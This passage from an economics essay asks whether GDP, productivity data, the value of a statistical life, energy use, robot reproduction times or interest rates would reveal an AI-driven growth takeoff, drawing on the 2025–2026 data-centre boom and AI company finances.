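GDP could also look ordinary while people used strong AI for important work. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that rules against using AI to change housing would probably not stop researchers from using it to make AI safer. In reply, one reader suggests asking which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a post about AI's economic impact, argues that weak economic effects are evidence against a slow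 takeoff that transforms the economy, but not against one in which AI improves gradually without transforming it.

Businesses also need time to adopt what regulators allow. American manufacturing productivity accelerated 40 years after Edison's power station opened. AI software could spread faster than electric motors because customers can often use it with equipment they already own. Robots would spread more slowly because companies have to build the robots and the factories that make them. But GDP includes construction as it happens, so a building boom could raise output before the factories opened. If the workers and materials came from other projects, however, the boom would change what the economy produced without raising total output much.

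Shortages of physical capital would slow AI progress too. Christiano points out that AI research needs computers and experiments as well as labour, so doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the results. Slower progress could give weaker systems more time to spread through the economy before stronger ones arrived.

The hardest delay to observe would come from laboratories using their best AI on research that earns nothing yet. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. Christiano therefore thinks progress could speed up when AI systems do as much work as millions of people, long before they match the world's billions of workers. Ten million people are about 0.3% of that workforce.

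National accounts usually value a company's own research at cost. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on computing to do research that would have taken $200 billion worth of human labour, the accounts record about $10 billion of investment. Christiano notes that the same takeoff could count as fast or slow depending on how people value AI research relative to other work. Valuing it at human wages would make measured output rise earlier.

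### A small sector that triples every year

Growth can take years to show in the total even without any of these delays. Suppose AI starts at 0.1% of world output and triples every year, while everything else grows 3% and relative prices stay constant. World growth is then

3% + AI's share of output at the start of the year × 197%.

The 197% is the gap between AI's growth of 200% and the 3% growth of everything else.

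| Year | AI's share at start of year | World growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 16% |
| 6 | 17% | 37% |

AI output multiplies 243-fold in the first five years, but world growth doesn't pass 30% until year 6, after AI's share of output has risen above 13.7%. Someone who watched only total output might look for a breakthrough in year 5 or 6, even though AI output had been growing at the same rate since year 1.

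World growth passes 5% in year 4 and 10% in year 5, so a 5% threshold gives only two years' more warning than a 30% one. The starting share and AI's growth rate affect the timing much more than the choice of threshold does. The next table gives the year in which world growth first exceeds 30%.

| Annual growth of AI output | AI starts at 0.01% of output | AI starts at 0.1% | AI starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
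| 50% | Year 27 | Year 21 | Year 15 |
| 100% | Year 14 | Year 10 | Year 7 |
| 200% | Year 8 | Year 6 | Year 4 |
| 900% | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 2 |

If AI output triples every year, a tenfold error in its starting share of GDP shifts the date when GDP accelerates by about two years. If AI output grows 50% a year, the same error shifts the date by about six years. Forecasters therefore need to know the sector's size as well as its growth rate, and they need a more accurate estimate of its size when growth is slower.

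If AI prices fall, GDP growth could take much longer to accelerate. Suppose AI output still triples every year from 0.1% of the total, but its price halves relative to everything else. Spending on AI then grows only 50% a year, so its weight in GDP rises slowly. World growth, measured with a chained Fisher index, would not pass 30% until year 16. If the price fell by two-thirds every year, spending on AI would not grow at all, and world growth would stay at about 3.1% or slightly less for as long as the boom lasted. Spending is also constant in Trammell's example of a good whose quantity doubles every year while its price halves.

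The calculation treats AI as a separate sector that has no effect on the rest of the economy. If AI made other industries more productive, total growth would rise sooner. If it mostly replaced work people already did, and those workers produced nothing else, the rest of the economy would shrink and total growth would rise later.

### When the figures would appear

Statistical agencies would add further delay. BEA normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it in each of the next two months. World figures take longer because the IMF has to combine figures from nearly 200 economies and estimate the missing ones. It publishes early estimates for a year the following January and full annual figures in April. A boom that began in January might not appear in the full annual figures until 15 months later.

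Ordinary revisions to growth estimates are tiny compared with a 30% threshold. For example, the IMF raised its estimate of world growth in 2025 from 3.4% to 3.5% between April and October 2026. Small differences matter more at the start of a boom. In the first table, AI adds only 0.2 percentage points to world growth in year 1 and 0.6 in year 2. Choosing between PPP and market exchange rates changes the world growth rate by about half a point, so nobody could confidently identify the boom from total GDP that early.

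National revisions can be much larger. Ireland's statistical office estimated that the economy grew 7.8% in 2015, then raised the figure to 26.3% four months later, mainly because multinational companies had moved valuable assets to Ireland. A revision that large could decide a bet on whether a country's growth passes a threshold, even if no technological transformation had occurred.

Tests that cover several years add more delay. The next table shows the results of some of these tests on the same path, where AI output starts at 0.1% of the total and triples every year.

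| Test | Year in which output passes it | Full world figures available |
|---|---|---|
| One year of growth above 10% | 5 | April of year 6 |
| One year of growth above 30% | 6 | April of year 7 |
| Output doubles over four years | 7 | April of year 8 |
| Five-year average growth above 30% | 8 | April of year 9 |

When the IMF published the first annual growth figure above 30%, in April of year 7, output would already be about 17% higher than at the end of year 6. The four-year doubling would appear in the figures only during year 8, when output would more than double. Christiano's test would classify this takeoff as slow, but people would have almost no time to act on the result.

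Quarterly figures from the largest economies could show an acceleration several months earlier. Multi-year averages are better at excluding brief booms and rebounds, but they take longer to show a change, so they are more useful for studying history than for giving a warning.

### What evidence would separate the two views

Ordinary world growth cannot settle the dispute, because it is consistent with both views while AI is still a small sector. Christiano thinks the biggest question is probably how much revenue advanced AI will generate before it transforms the economy. If that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thinks a slow takeoff by the doubling test is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the result depends heavily on how one values speculative investments in AI.

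Some supporters of slow takeoff would already count large AI revenues as evidence for their view. Suppose that, in a fast takeoff, AI revenue just before growth explodes is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $100 billion would then rule out four of the six ranges and shift the odds threefold towards slow takeoff. But someone who expects a fast takeoff may reject those ranges because they think a very different kind of AI will cause it, and that today's systems could earn almost any amount first. Revenue would then be weak evidence about takeoff speed until it became large enough to transform the economy by itself.

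The gap between the best systems in laboratories and the best systems on sale may be more informative. If companies release their most capable systems within months, businesses have more chance to use weaker AI before much stronger AI exists. If secrecy, cost or regulation widens the gap to several years, Kokotajlo's order of events becomes more likely. The order in which AI learns skills also matters. A system that excelled at persuasion or cyberattacks but was too unreliable for most office work would support Kokotajlo's view, while one that could run a warehouse but not a political campaign would support Christiano's.

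In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that a year of 10% world growth was very likely before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from the pandemic, but agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of what Christiano predicted. On Kokotajlo's view, growth would still look normal when the point of no return arrived, so no growth figure could support his view as clearly in time to be useful. This is a practical reason to watch a variable that could change sooner. Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI projects a significantly better measure than GWP.

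## What do the accounts show of AI in 2025 and 2026?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that American companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. That is about 2.5% of US GDP, a larger share than in the telecoms and fibre boom of the late 1990s. The current boom is a chance to check how much of a new technology's progress shows up in the national accounts.

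### Growth and productivity in 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted all year, so output rose about 1.1% in those three months. Quarterly rates vary widely, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows rates of 0.1% and 4% for the first two quarters of 2025 and 0.2% for the fourth. Forecasts cited in Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) put the rate for the fourth quarter of 2026 at 2.9%.

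World growth has not picked up either, since the IMF's 3.1% forecast for 2026 is below its 3.5% estimate for 2025.

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but no faster than its average since 2019. BLS published its figure before BEA raised third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, so its next estimate of productivity growth will probably be 0.2 or 0.3 points higher.

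About a third of that revision reflected lower measured prices instead of higher spending. BEA raised real growth by 0.9 points but nominal growth by only 0.6, from 5.6% to 6.2%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the BLS had revised software prices. The deflator for one type of product can evidently change the whole economy's quarterly growth rate by a few tenths of a point.

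### From 90% of growth to almost none

In September 2025 Furman calculated that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of the year without investment in data centres and information-processing technology (Fortune, 2025). People soon restated this as a claim that AI had produced over 90% of American growth. A few months later, economists at Goldman Sachs said that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025.

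The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* describes the dispute and gives two intermediate estimates, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and one from Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter. S&P Global, a financial data company, published another.

| Estimate by | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Data centres and information-processing technology, imports included | About 90% of GDP growth |
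| S&P Global | First half of 2025 | Data centres and high-tech spending, imports included | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
| St. Louis Fed | First nine months of 2025 | Business spending related to AI, including all software and research | 39% of GDP growth |
| Politano | All of 2025 | AI-related spending, minus imports | 0.2 of 2.2 points, or 9% |
| Goldman Sachs | All of 2025 | AI investment, minus imports | "Basically zero" |

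AI's share of GDP growth depends on total growth as well as on AI. If AI investment contributes one percentage point, it accounts for all growth when GDP grows 1%, but only a quarter when GDP grows 4%. Total growth was weak and erratic in early 2025, when businesses were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect. Hannah Rubinton, who co-wrote the St. Louis Fed's analysis, thinks this made AI look more important than it was. She says the analysis's 39% figure is probably the maximum, because it includes software, computers and research that may be unrelated to AI.

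S&P Global's figure is a share of private domestic demand, which is consumer spending plus private fixed investment. A server imported from Taiwan adds its full price to that total, so the measure is useful for judging how eager Americans are to spend, but not how much they produce. Private domestic demand grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter of 2026, much faster than GDP.

### How imports cancel investment

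Most of the disagreement comes from the treatment of imported chips. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million. It pays $25 million to American builders and suppliers, and $75 million for servers made in Asia. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million.

Imported servers do not lower GDP, although some accounts of the dispute give that impression. Their cost is counted in investment and then subtracted as imports, so the two cancel. Furman's 2025 calculation removed the whole $100 million of investment but still subtracted the matching $75 million of imports, which made growth without the boom look weaker than it would have been.

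The result is sensitive to how much of the equipment is imported. In a 2026 article, Furman assumes that imports supply 75% of the extra spending, with shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. CCIA, a technology trade association that wants the government to hold off on chip tariffs, cites figures that imply a lower share. IT equipment made up 78% of data-centre spending in 2024, and the World Trade Organization estimates that 70–90% of AI computing equipment in the US is imported. Multiplying these gives an import share of 55–70%.

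By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. If imports supplied 55% of that, the rest would add about 0.6% to GDP. With an import share of 75%, the addition would be 0.3%, and with 90%, only 0.1%. Goldman's "basically zero" requires nearly all of the increase in 2025 to have been imported. That could happen in a year when companies mostly filled existing buildings with new computers. Furman says that trade data imply an import share even higher than his 75%.

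The same offset occurred in late 2026. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter, while imports of all kinds took 2.58 points off GDP growth. GDP growth was published as 4.3%, so the other components must have added about 6.9 points.

Imports cancel out in gross world product, so all of the extra spending counts. That spending is about $430 billion a year, or 0.35% of world output at market exchange rates. Even if none of it had displaced other production, it would have raised world growth by only about 0.15 percentage points a year since the boom began in mid-2024.

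Some recent estimates are still large. In November 2026 the investment firm Apollo calculated that AI investment had added about 1.3 points to real GDP growth over three quarters, or 65% of the roughly 2% total (Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*). Software and computers contributed most. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the import figures unless it counts foreign computers in full, as the early estimates for 2025 did. Imports matter less for software because American companies write much of it domestically, but Rubinton's caveat applies there too, since businesses also buy a lot of software unrelated to AI.

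### What would have happened without the boom?

Deducting imports still doesn't show how the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the electricians who wire data centres would have worked on offices or factories instead, and the Federal Reserve might have set lower interest rates. Furman tried to allow for these effects in November 2026 by simulating the economy with and without the boom. He used FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting.

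He found that the build-out alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026 and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the rise in AI companies' share prices doubled the effect on GDP to 0.6% and brought the fall in unemployment to 0.3 points. Higher share prices raise GDP because shareholders who feel richer spend more, though GDP excludes the capital gains themselves because they are not production. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

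These percentages refer to the level of GDP after more than two years. The build-out added a little over 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and the two effects together added less than 0.3. If data-centre spending continued at 1.6% of GDP, the level it is on track to reach by the end of 2026, the build-out's effect on the level of GDP would grow to 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending also rose by another 0.5% of GDP each year, the effect would be 0.7%.

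The simulation leaves out everything that AI does once the data centres are running. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the evidence debatable and leaves the effect out. He also excludes any direct productivity gain from the new equipment. The people in his simulation form their expectations from past data, so they don't spend or invest in anticipation of future AI. He warns that this is a single model. The simulation gives a reasonable estimate of how much the boom has stimulated demand, but it cannot show whether a technological transition has started.

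There are signs that the boom has replaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for costs, construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell 13% in a year. High interest rates and tariffs could explain some of that. Still, a forecaster who looked only at spending on data centres would overestimate how much total output had risen.

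The same model implies that if the build-out stopped and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That slowdown would be noticeable but far milder than a recession. Part of this scenario may already have begun, since technology shares fell sharply in November 2026.

### Has AI made workers more productive?

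In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, argued that the payoff had arrived. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. His evidence was that the BLS had cut its count of jobs by about 403,000 while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. He concluded that businesses were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". (He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.)

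The 3.7% figure for GDP growth was probably a forecast, since Mint, an Indian business newspaper, gives the official estimate from February 20 as 1.4%. The rate now stands at 0.2%. Annual growth of 3.7% adds 0.9% to output in a quarter, and 0.2% adds almost nothing. If Brynjolfsson was comparing the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, this change alone would cut his estimate from 2.7% to about 1.8%. If he was comparing annual averages, the cut would be only 0.2 percentage points. Mint's own estimate, from GDP and hours worked, was about 1.9%, just below the long-run average.

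Labour productivity can also rise even when ways of working don't improve. This can happen when companies install more equipment for each worker. Mint reports that San Francisco Fed research that tries to remove the effect of the investment boom finds underlying gains close to zero. Productivity can also rise when the mix of workers changes. Tighter immigration policy reduced employment in farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and that raises the average even if no individual produces more.

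Economists at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. The timing supports this, because productivity growth rose to 2.2% a year over a period that began three years before ChatGPT and has not clearly increased since. But the economists expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually, and think most of the transition is still to come.

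Data on individual industries are a little more favourable to AI. In Highfill and Samuels's main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of other inputs. The results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, which is a serious weakness for such a new technology.

### How much work involves AI?

Surveys of workers are another way to estimate the effect. Mint cites research by Alex Bick and colleagues, who estimate that the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025. But most of them used it for a small part of their work. The share of all working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

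Studies of workplaces typically find that AI raises productivity by 15–30% on the tasks where people use it. Multiplying that gain by the increase of 1.6 points in hours gives

1.6% × 15% = 0.24% and 1.6% × 30% = 0.48%

which matches Mint's estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 points to annual productivity growth. Mint considers even this too high, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use.

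By the same arithmetic, this kind of AI use is far from producing explosive growth. If every hour of work involved AI within a year, and each hour became 30% more productive, output per hour would rise about 28%. Growth would then return to normal unless AI kept improving or took over whole jobs.

Companies' own reports also suggest that AI use is wide but shallow. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives said that AI had made their firms more productive and that they expected larger gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In another survey, cited by Mint, executives used AI for about one and a half hours a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Apollo, which credits AI with 65% of recent growth,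 also claims in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI has brought no financial benefit to American companies outside technology. Both claims can be true, because building a data centre adds to GDP before the centre helps any customer.

### Prices are rising too

AI's clearest effect on prices so far has been to raise some of them. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that software prices have also risen. Together these increases have raised headline inflation.

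Spending figures exaggerate the industry's physical growth because prices have risen. For software, however, the accounts could understate growth in real output. Carollo and colleagues suggest that prices may have risen partly because software companies have added AI features, and a price index could record the whole increase as inflation.

### AI companies' revenue is not their value added

AI revenue is growing far faster than anything in the accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 in an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives these figures.

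| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |

Auditors must check the annual figures in an S-1 but usually not the half-year ones, so the last row is probably unaudited. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that the filing also has a blank space for run-rate revenue. AI companies like to quote this figure, which projects recent sales over a full year and can be much higher than any revenue they have yet earned. Growth may not continue at the same pace. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) observes that it slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

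Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, an increase of about $15 billion. American GDP over six months is about $16 trillion, so the increase equaled roughly 0.1% of GDP.

The company's contribution to GDP is smaller than its revenue, because it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the half-year. If it rented all of that, deducting the expense leaves value added of about $7.3 billion, or 0.05% of GDP. Deducting its other purchases would lower this figure, but statisticians would add back some of its research costs as investment.

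Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion, which Nolan (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is even less informative about production. About $72 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's rise in value increased what it owed to holders of certain convertible securities. National accounts exclude such changes. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion.

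Adding up the revenues of several AI companies counts the same money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $100, and the AI company pays $55 of that to a cloud provider. The two technology companies report revenue of $155, but their combined value added is at most $100. If the law firm earns the same fees as before, its value added falls by $100 and GDP does not change. GDP would rise only if the firm took on more work, or if staff it no longer needed produced something elsewhere. The same caution applies to Carollo and colleagues' finding that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output, because gross output is close to total sales.

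### No transition, an early one or a missed one?

American output is almost certainly not growing 30% a year unnoticed. Price indexes would have to overstate inflation by more than 20 points a year to hide such growth. BEA measures the economy from the income side by adding up wages, profits and other earnings, and this total grew at 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as GDP. The match suggests that BEA isn't overlooking large amounts of paid activity. It doesn't show whether the price indexes are accurate, because BEA adjusts both totals with the same deflator.

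Korinek and McKelvey estimate that fully recording improvements in AI quality could have raised measured American growth in 2025 from 2.2% to nearly 4% at most. The official figures therefore rule out an explosion, but not a substantial acceleration.

Telling an early transition from none is harder because the expected effects are so small. Mint's calculation gives AI at most half a point of annual productivity growth, and today's figures would look much the same with or without it. If ordinary fluctuations move annual growth by about 1.5 points around its trend, it would take about 35 years of data to be 95% confident that the trend had risen by half a point. It would take nine years to detect a rise of one point, two years for two points, and one year for three.

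Low productivity growth is weak evidence against a transition. The productivity J-curve predicts it, and so does the calculation in which a small AI sector triples its output every year. Computers were also common for years before productivity rose. But we would also expect low productivity growth if AI remained a modest technology. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note from July recommends watching whether AI's effects spread from investment to employment and productivity across the economy, and finds limited signs of this so far.

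The size of the investment boom doesn't show how much AI will change production either, since investors can spend heavily on a technology that disappoints them. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, compare earlier booms by their average share of American GDP. Investment averaged 2.3% for railways between 1865 and 1890 and 1.1% for telecoms and fibre between 1996 and 2003. Electrification averaged only 0.5% between 1905 and 1920, although electric motors went on to transform manufacturing. They put the AI build-out at 1.9% for 2022 to 2029, which includes several years of forecasts.

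Rapid growth in revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful, but Anthropic's annualized sales in the second quarter of 2026 were only about $46 billion. Christiano would want to see tens of trillions before concluding that takeoff will be slow. A more direct sign would be several years of faster productivity growth in industries that neither build data centres nor sell AI. If economy-wide productivity grew by more than 4% a year for two years, neither ordinary fluctuations nor an investment boom that relies mostly on imported equipment would be a likely explanation.

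## Which other variables could register the change?

Trammell doubts that any single number could replace real GDP, because people who ask how fast the world is changing may want to know different things. He would track energy use to see how quickly people are using up the resources available to them, and a measure based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) to see how well off people are. He tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a guide to how fast the change will feel, provided that people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. All three measures would probably respond late. Interest rates and figures from inside AI companies could move sooner, but they are harder to interpret.

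### What people pay to stay alive

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life* gives the example of a worker who wants at least $100 to accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Dividing $100 by that risk gives a VSL of $10 million.

Trammell and Jones use the VSL to estimate how much better life has become. Someone who dies loses all the utility of their remaining life. Someone who pays for safety loses only the utility of whatever else the money would have bought. The VSL is therefore the ratio

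VSL = utility of remaining life ÷ utility of one more dollar.

The ratio can rise because life has improved or because an extra dollar matters less, for example after inflation. Separating the two requires some way to compare the worth of a dollar in different years, and interest rates provide one. Suppose a safe bond pays 5%. People who are just willing to buy it must value $1.05 next year about as much as $1 today. If they discount next year's utility by 1% merely because it comes later, an extra dollar must be worth about 4% less to them next year than it is now. So

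growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + discount rate − interest rate.

Between 1940 and 2024, the American value of a statistical life (VSL) grew 6.0% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. With a discount rate of 1%, these figures imply that lifetime utility grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold in total. In another version, where the VSL rises in proportion to income, lifetime utility grew about fivefold. The conventional method, which puts growth in real consumption into a fixed utility function, gives only about a doubling.

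The VSL method needs no price index, because expected inflation raises both the VSL and the interest rate and so cancels out. The method also makes no assumption about which goods people buy. In the economy of food and string quartets, GDP growth slowed after the invention of quartets, but people would have paid more to stay alive and enjoy them.

The results for shorter periods are less convincing.

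| Period | Growth in VSL | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

Taken literally, the last row means that lifetime utility fell by about a fifth while personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread, but the source of the VSL also changes in 1980. The earlier figures come from a study by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who used one method throughout, and the 2024 figure is the US Department of Transportation's $13.7 million. In an earlier calculation in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that we could not learn much from combining the two sources.

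The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate on Treasury bills because investors accept a low return on bills in exchange for safety and convenience. Each further percentage point lowers measured utility growth by one point a year, which divides the 2024 level by about 2.3. If the correct rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The result for the earlier decades is less sensitive to the rate. Trammell's own calculation for 1940 to 1980 assumed a safe return of about 7% a year and no discounting, and utility still grew 61%, compared with 46% by the conventional method.

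Trammell also lists reasons why the VSL might have risen without life getting better. People may have become more afraid of death, perhaps because fewer believe in heaven, or they may judge workplace risks differently. They may also have saved as a precaution against disasters that never came, which would have kept interest rates low. He takes the result as slight evidence for each of these explanations as well as for faster growth in utility.

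The value of a statistical life (VSL) could signal a technological transformation early. It covers a person's whole expected life, so it could rise before the improvements arrived if people saw them coming. Fear of an AI catastrophe would lower it by shortening the life people expected to have. But nobody measures the VSL accurately enough to detect a change within a few years, so it seems better suited to judging a transformation decades later.

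*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) builds a more conventional index of welfare from consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. It expresses a country's welfare as a percentage of American consumption. A score of 50% means that someone would be equally happy to live a random life in that country or a random American life with half the consumption. The index would register a cure for cancer or a shorter working week, which GDP could largely miss, and it uses data that many countries already collect. However, Trammell points out that because it includes real consumption, it has the same problems as real GDP when new goods appear. It is probably the more reliable measure for comparing countries today, but it would be little help if new goods were the reason GDP had become misleading.

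### Energy use and industrial output

A joule is the same amount of energy every year, so adding up energy use requires no prices. The Baumol effect can't shrink a fast-growing use of energy, and the total doesn't depend on the order of events. This makes energy a natural measure of physical scale, and Barnett's bet with Sanders uses it alongside gross world product (GWP).

Energy use might not show the change early. As with GDP, a small AI sector could triple its use every year for several years before the total grew much faster. But unlike its share of GDP, AI's share of energy use doesn't shrink when its price falls, so low AI prices can't keep a physical boom from showing up in total energy use.

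Better efficiency can keep explosive growth from showing up in energy use. If AI systems did ten times as much work with a tenth of the energy per task, total energy use would not change. Energy use would therefore not show the growth in Korinek's scenario, which comes mainly from software. Accounting conventions can also distort the figures. A coal plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity burns 2.5 joules of fuel for every joule it delivers. If solar panels replace the plant and statisticians count only the electricity the panels produce, recorded primary energy falls 60% although customers receive as much power as before. Energy use could also overstate the change if power became so cheap that people wasted it.

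Tonnes of steel or cement also need no price weights, but each measure covers only one material. A country can multiply its steel output by building ordinary cities, and producers could switch to other materials during a technological boom. A broad index of industrial production covers more, but statisticians have to weight its components, usually by value added, so it can go wrong in the same ways as GDP, as Hoffmann's index of British industry did.

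### How fast machines could reproduce

A more direct sign would be how long a set of machines takes to make another set like itself, including the factories and mines it depends on. This measures how fast the economy could grow, even if that growth hasn't happened yet. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this time might fall in three stages.

In the first stage, robots are still scarce and AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that the number of manual workers would double. Multiplied together, these factors give 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. A tenfold increase in physical output over five years, for example, would require growth of 58% a year, so physical output could pass the 30% threshold before robots can build other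 robots.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could double about once a year with today's physical technology if mental work were fully automated. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, growing about 12% a year. The third stage is much more speculative because it depends on nanotechnology, meaning machines that build structures at a very small scale.

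Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast interview, also gives an estimate of roughly annual doubling. The estimate is based on input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. By tracing the materials, energy and equipment needed to make a set of machines, a researcher can estimate how quickly the economy could duplicate itself if labour were free. According to the interview's summary, the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Davidson and Hadshar also work at Forethought, so the two estimates may share assumptions.

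Machines cannot yet reproduce without people, so forecasters have no reproduction time to track. They could instead track the human hours that go into each robot, including hours worked at suppliers. If that number fell from thousands towards zero, the supply of workers would soon stop limiting the supply of robots. A factory where robots assemble robots would be a false alarm if its chip and motor suppliers still employed people. Simple counts of robots are even easier to misread, because a basic mechanical arm counts the same as a general-purpose machine.

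### What interest rates should show

The price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years, so it could register explosive growth before output statistics, which describe the past. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the expectation of explosive growth would sharply raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

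The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, growth of 30% would imply a rate of 16%.

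An expected catastrophe would have a similar effect, since people who doubt they will be alive in 30 years have less reason to save. A 5% chance of extinction each year would add about five percentage points to ρ. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the extreme cases "doom" and "bliss", and show that bond prices can't distinguish them in their model, because an extra dollar is useless both to people who are dead and to people who already have everything they want.

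Chow and colleagues support the argument with data on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real yields have tended to precede faster growth. In surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, expected growth and real rates also tend to move together. These data are useful evidence of the effect's direction, but they cover growth differences of a few percentage points, so they cannot confirm the rule at 30% growth.

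Share prices are more ambiguous, although Kokotajlo prefers the market value of leading AI projects to gross world product as a signal. Faster growth could raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits, and a likely catastrophe would lower share prices too. One company's shares can also rise because investors expect it to take business from its rivals.

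### Why a low rate is weak evidence against an explosion

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, when 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. But long-term yields respond weakly until investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, so a low rate is compatible with a fairly high chance of it.

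The table applies the Ramsey rule to a simple case. Growth per person is 1% for ten years, and then either stays at 1% or jumps to 30% for the next twenty. Impatience is 1% and σ is 1.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.35% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
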